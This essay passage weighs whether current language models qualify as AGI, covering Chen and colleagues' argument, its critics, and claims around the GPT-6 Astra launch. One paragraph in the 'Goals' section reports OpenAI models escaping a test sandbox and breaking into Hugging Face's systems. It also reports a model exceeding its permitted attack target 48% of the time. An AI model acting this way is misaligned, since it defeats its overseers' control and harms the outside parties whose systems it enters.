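It is also fair to ask a test's supporters what result would satisfy them. ARC Prize calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target" and plans new versions as AI improves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the designers look for tasks that machines currently do badly. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a system falls short of people, provided the system had a fair way to take it. A high score shows only that the system has closed that particular gap.

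Legg proposes a similar search for things that people can typically do and a machine can't, but he gives the examiners only a month or two. The limit is arbitrary, but it makes the test possible to pass.

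## The claim that existing systems already qualify

Some researchers think existing systems are already AGI and see no need for a further test. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made this claim in a 2023 essay. According to Musser, they based it on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He says language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in a language model. They are more separate in people, since someone who loses the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music.

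The models of 2023 could handle a broad range of tasks but were not very skilled at them. Models were much better by February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does.

### The argument in four steps

Chen and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists of enough breadth (abilities in areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and enough depth (strong performance in those areas). It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of working, or superintelligence.
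3. Current language models show this breadth and depth.
4. The best explanation is that they have general intelligence.

They don't say how much is enough, and they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Instead they rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Johnson describes the tiers of evidence they give for the third step.

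| Tier | What a system has to show | Chen and colleagues' verdict on current models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert level | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people achieve them |

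### Whether people have general intelligence

The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the first step. She says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," because different problems require different abilities. Chen and colleagues call this kind of view coherent but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. They add that Turing would have assumed, as they do, that people have general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He says Turing had a clear idea of a universal computer, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can, but it isn't obvious that he would have applied the idea to intelligence.

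Chen and colleagues ignore Gopnik, but this does little to weaken their argument, because Chen, the lead author, states their conclusion as a conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." That could be true even if nobody has general intelligence. But if people have only a collection of separate abilities, a machine has to match them one at a time, and a few impressive successes are weaker evidence that it has. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that current systems may qualify in one sense and not in another.

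### How much breadth and depth is enough

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. The philosopher Edward Feser criticizes this definition in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He says it is circular, because a "cognitive" task usually means one that takes intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, like defining gold as a yellowish metal, which would include fool's gold. He would define intelligence as the connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically between propositions.

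The circularity is easy to fix with a list of tasks or faculties, like the one Burnell and colleagues drew up. The other objection rests on the assumption that a perfect imitation of intelligence would still not be real intelligence. Chen and colleagues disagree because they think intelligence is a matter of function, which different materials could support.

A greater weakness is that their standard becomes easier to meet as the argument goes on. Suppose people can do 1,000 kinds of cognitive task and a model can do 700 of them, spread across every field, at expert level. The model has considerable breadth and depth, but it can't do "almost all" of what people can.

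Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. They need to show that controlling a body is not a cognitive task, and their example of Stephen Hawking doesn't show that.

In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter complains that Chen and colleagues set a low bar whenever it suits them. They excuse a model from matching number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics because no person has mastered both. But the model has far more data, memory and energy than any person. The commenter compares this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. The objection is a demand for efficiency, which Chollet would support.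 Chen and colleagues treat efficiency as a possible result of intelligence, not as part of intelligence itself.

### Whether the evidence is strong enough

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that doing well on benchmarks is not the same as being flexible in the real world. They say AGI originally meant robust competence that carries over to new situations, and that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by redefining the term.

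Their account fits Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, but ten years earlier Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" for machines that could replace people in industry and war.

Chen and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for the models. This is true, but we already know a lot about people. When a student wins an olympiad medal, we can assume that she remembers yesterday's conversation and could learn to run a shop. We would have to test a model with the same medal for both abilities.

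Others call language models "stochastic parrots" that only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail at truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that all intelligence, including human intelligence, has to extract structure from correlations in data. This answers the objection about where the models' abilities come from, but it doesn't show how far those abilities extend to new problems.

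A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that the models can interpolate, or fill in between known examples, but can't extrapolate beyond them. A model could write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern because it has seen both, but the commenter saw no reason to expect it to produce an original proof or an "Eleanor Rigby". Another commenter replied that the distinction is hard to apply outside toy examples, because a model's inputs vary in so many ways at once that almost anything new falls outside the training examples in some respect.

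Mathematics provides better evidence. In early 2026 researchers reported AI-assisted solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but warned that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. Some earlier AI-assisted solutions had turned out to be in the literature already. By September Astra had helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, as Fried (2026) reports in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The claim that these systems never produce anything new is getting harder to defend, though mathematicians may still disagree about how original the methods are.

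### False statements

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that this is becoming less common, and that people also have false memories, biases and illusions. The philosopher Elisa Freschi answers on Daily Nous that models make completely different kinds of mistakes than people do. This difference alone isn't a strong objection, since an intelligent alien might make strange mistakes too.

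Another commenter there makes a better argument. The commenter thinks a language model's errors are unpredictable, whereas a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is weak, and her errors will probably be mostly in those areas.

Suppose two advisers each answer 100 questions and get 10 wrong. The first marks 12 answers as doubtful, including 9 of her errors. After a colleague checks those 12, only one mistake remains among the other 88. The second adviser marks nothing, so the colleague has to check all 100. The advisers are equally accurate, but the first needs much less supervision.

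Researchers can test this objection by having people and models rate their confidence in each answer, then checking whether low-confidence answers are more often wrong. Comparing people's error rates with a model's doesn't answer the objection.

### Goals

Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically start only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, because the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner, on Daily Nous, thinks they dismiss the requirement too quickly. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively.

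Events since February have complicated the example. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped from a sandbox (a closed computing environment) and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*. OpenAI then tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's account in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*.

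A model that goes beyond its target chooses its own means, which the Oracle never does, but it may still be pursuing a goal that someone else set. Definitions differ on whether choosing the means is enough. Newell and Simon's general intelligent action allows goals set from outside, while OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, which would exclude the Oracle.

### Learning that lasts

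Critics also point out that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. The two would be equally skilled at chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner would be more intelligent if both had started with the same knowledge.

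The chess example also leaves out the ability to keep learning. Both masters could learn bridge next month and still know how to play next year. A language model can learn a new game during a conversation, but it retains nothing afterwards unless the software running it saves a record or its developer trains it again.

It is important to know which thing is supposed to be intelligent, a question that a commenter on Leiter Reports raises about the whole debate. If it is a single conversation, its memory is lost when it ends. If it is the model, it takes part in a huge number of conversations at once without learning from any of them as they happen.

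David Duffy offers a good defence of the models on Daily Nous. He compares them to people with neurological deficits such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and doubts that such deficits rule out general intelligence. He is surely right about the patients, but someone with severe amnesia can't learn a new job or follow a university course, which are ordinary cognitive tasks. Amnesia is therefore compatible with "enough breadth and depth", but much harder to reconcile with doing "almost all" the cognitive tasks that people can do. Chen and colleagues' argument works best with the first, weaker standard.

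### Whether intelligence is the best explanation

Chen and colleagues point out that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, not by looking inside their heads. They think we should judge machines the same way.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that how an answer came about is also evidence of whether a system is intelligent. We can usually tell at a glance whether something in a grocery store grew on a plant, but a glance would not be enough if we knew that many people were making convincing fake fruit. He also revives the example of a gigantic table of stored replies, which could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He would more readily infer intelligence from the answers of a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

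Maudlin's table shows that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but not that language models are like the table, whose makers had to store an answer to every possible question in advance. He cites the models as proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and have no explanation for people's cognitive behaviour other than intelligence. But engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) through statistical optimisation. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do, without adding intelligence. To establish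 AGI, he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

Knowing a model's training objective is not enough to know how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that "we do not understand why we were successful". Similarly, natural selection explains why people have brains that can do algebra, but not how they do it.

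Vannacci's condition is also too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, people would still be intelligent. A machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does, so no machine whose mechanism we fully understood could qualify.

Feser denies that we can infer intelligence from a program's performance. The magicians Penn and Teller use sleight of hand, so we know that they only simulate magic, however good their tricks are. In the same way, he says, a better program is only a better simulation of intelligence.

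Feser's reason is essentially Searle's, that computers handle symbols by their form alone, so it applies to every computer, however capable. A reader asked on Feser's blog whether he thought there was any specific behaviour that computers would never produce. If there isn't, his argument can't help decide whether existing systems meet a definition of AGI based only on performance.

### From "general intelligence" to "AGI"

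*Turing cycles* also accuses Chen and colleagues of slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". According to the paper, people recently adopted "AGI" to mean something beyond ordinary AI because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all machine learning. Many now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, so the term suggests machines like Commander Data from *Star Trek*, even though Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish AGI from superintelligence.

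Calling a machine with general intelligence an artificial general intelligence is harmless if the term is taken literally. Legg proposed the term more than twenty years ago, so it is also older than the charge suggests.

In its usual sense, AGI has to match people at most or all cognitive tasks, and many listeners will take "AGI has arrived" to mean that a machine can now do their jobs. An argument that existing systems have enough breadth and depth to qualify as AGI doesn't support that conclusion. Chen and colleagues fairly complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability and instant learning, which we don't require of individual people. But existing systems may still disappoint an employer who asks only for ordinary reliability and gradual learning.

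### The claims of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which sells the model, said that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about that time. Fried reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim.

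Blick comments that nobody can refute a claim of AGI as long as AGI is a feeling. But Blick also describes Brockman's more practical argument that a single system now solves hard scientific problems and does ordinary office work, using the same interfaces that people use. His argument resembles Chen and colleagues' appeal to breadth and depth.

Earlier in 2026, Brockman had come closer to setting a standard. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI to be uneven, but with a floor that covered almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. OpenAI's own results for Astra don't demonstrate such a floor. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, but it is hard to say how far short it falls without human scores on the same tasks.

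Jensen Huang's post about the arrival of AGI also mentioned the Nvidia hardware behind Astra and said another 400,000 chips were about to come online. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that the post contained no definition and no further evidence. Huang had said earlier in the year that AGI existed, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular billion-dollar app. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

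TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that Huang had recently called the term effectively meaningless, and suggests that he was trying to sell chips. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### What the critics found missing

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar environments, an approach he has promoted for nearly a decade. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected the model to perform best in areas where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

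Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. Bach objected to how much text and computing power current systems need.

| Critic | What he finds missing | Does a typical adult have it? |
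|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Robust performance on open-ended tasks | Yes, in familiar work |
| Walsh | Simple abilities that children have | Yes |
| Goertzel | A creative spark | Depends how much creativity he means |
| Bach | Learning and reasoning from far less data and computing | Yes |

Goertzel's remark that Astra does nothing he couldn't do is a poor objection to calling it human-level AI, since a machine could be at human level without doing more than a capable researcher can. Its lack of a creative spark might matter more, but if he means the originality of an exceptional scientist, that is an objection to calling Astra full AGI in Legg's sense rather than minimal AGI.

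Walsh's objection is closer to Legg's own standard, and Legg too thought it premature to declare AGI achieved.

### Disputes that evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly what Astra could do, because they are largely about how to use the words. They include whether the Oracle of Delphi is generally intelligent, whether a perfect simulation of understanding is enough, and whether severe amnesia disqualifies a machine. On these questions, people can only say which definition they mean.

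Walsh's prediction is different because someone could test it by looking for the tasks. An examiner would need to show that nearly all eight-year-olds can do a task and that Astra fails it repeatedly, even when it is reworded. A single odd mistake wouldn't be enough, since people make those too.

Whether systems can retain what they learn is also a question of fact. An examiner could invent a company whose products, rules and exceptions appear in no training data. A system would work there for three months alongside newly hired people, and all of them could keep notes and would get the same corrections. Each month the examiner would give them new cases and count how often they repeated a mistake that had already been corrected. For comparison, a second copy of the system would start every day with its notes erased.

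If the copy with notes improved about as much as the people did, and the other copy didn't, that would show that the system could learn a job. If the two copies did equally well at the end, the experience would have made no lasting difference. Hendrycks and colleagues expect workarounds such as saved notes to fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience, so the experiment would also test their prediction. If the notes worked, critics could still deny that they were real memory, but that would be a disagreement about what the word "memory" means.

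A few successful demonstrations are weak evidence that a system is reliable over long tasks. A system with a 74% success rate would complete ten out of ten week-long projects about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in four with 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 projects without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

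Professionals also fail, so they would have to do the same projects under the same conditions, and the examiner would need to record which errors each side caught before delivery. Serious errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, should count for more than trivial ones, such as a misspelled heading, because only the serious ones are a good reason to keep a person in charge.

Astra's published results don't provide this evidence. At the launch, Blick noted that the main performance figures came from OpenAI and that no comprehensive independent evaluation had appeared yet. After 28 September, Live Science was still reporting complaints from outside evaluators that inflated scores and opaque testing made it hard to tell how reliable the model was.
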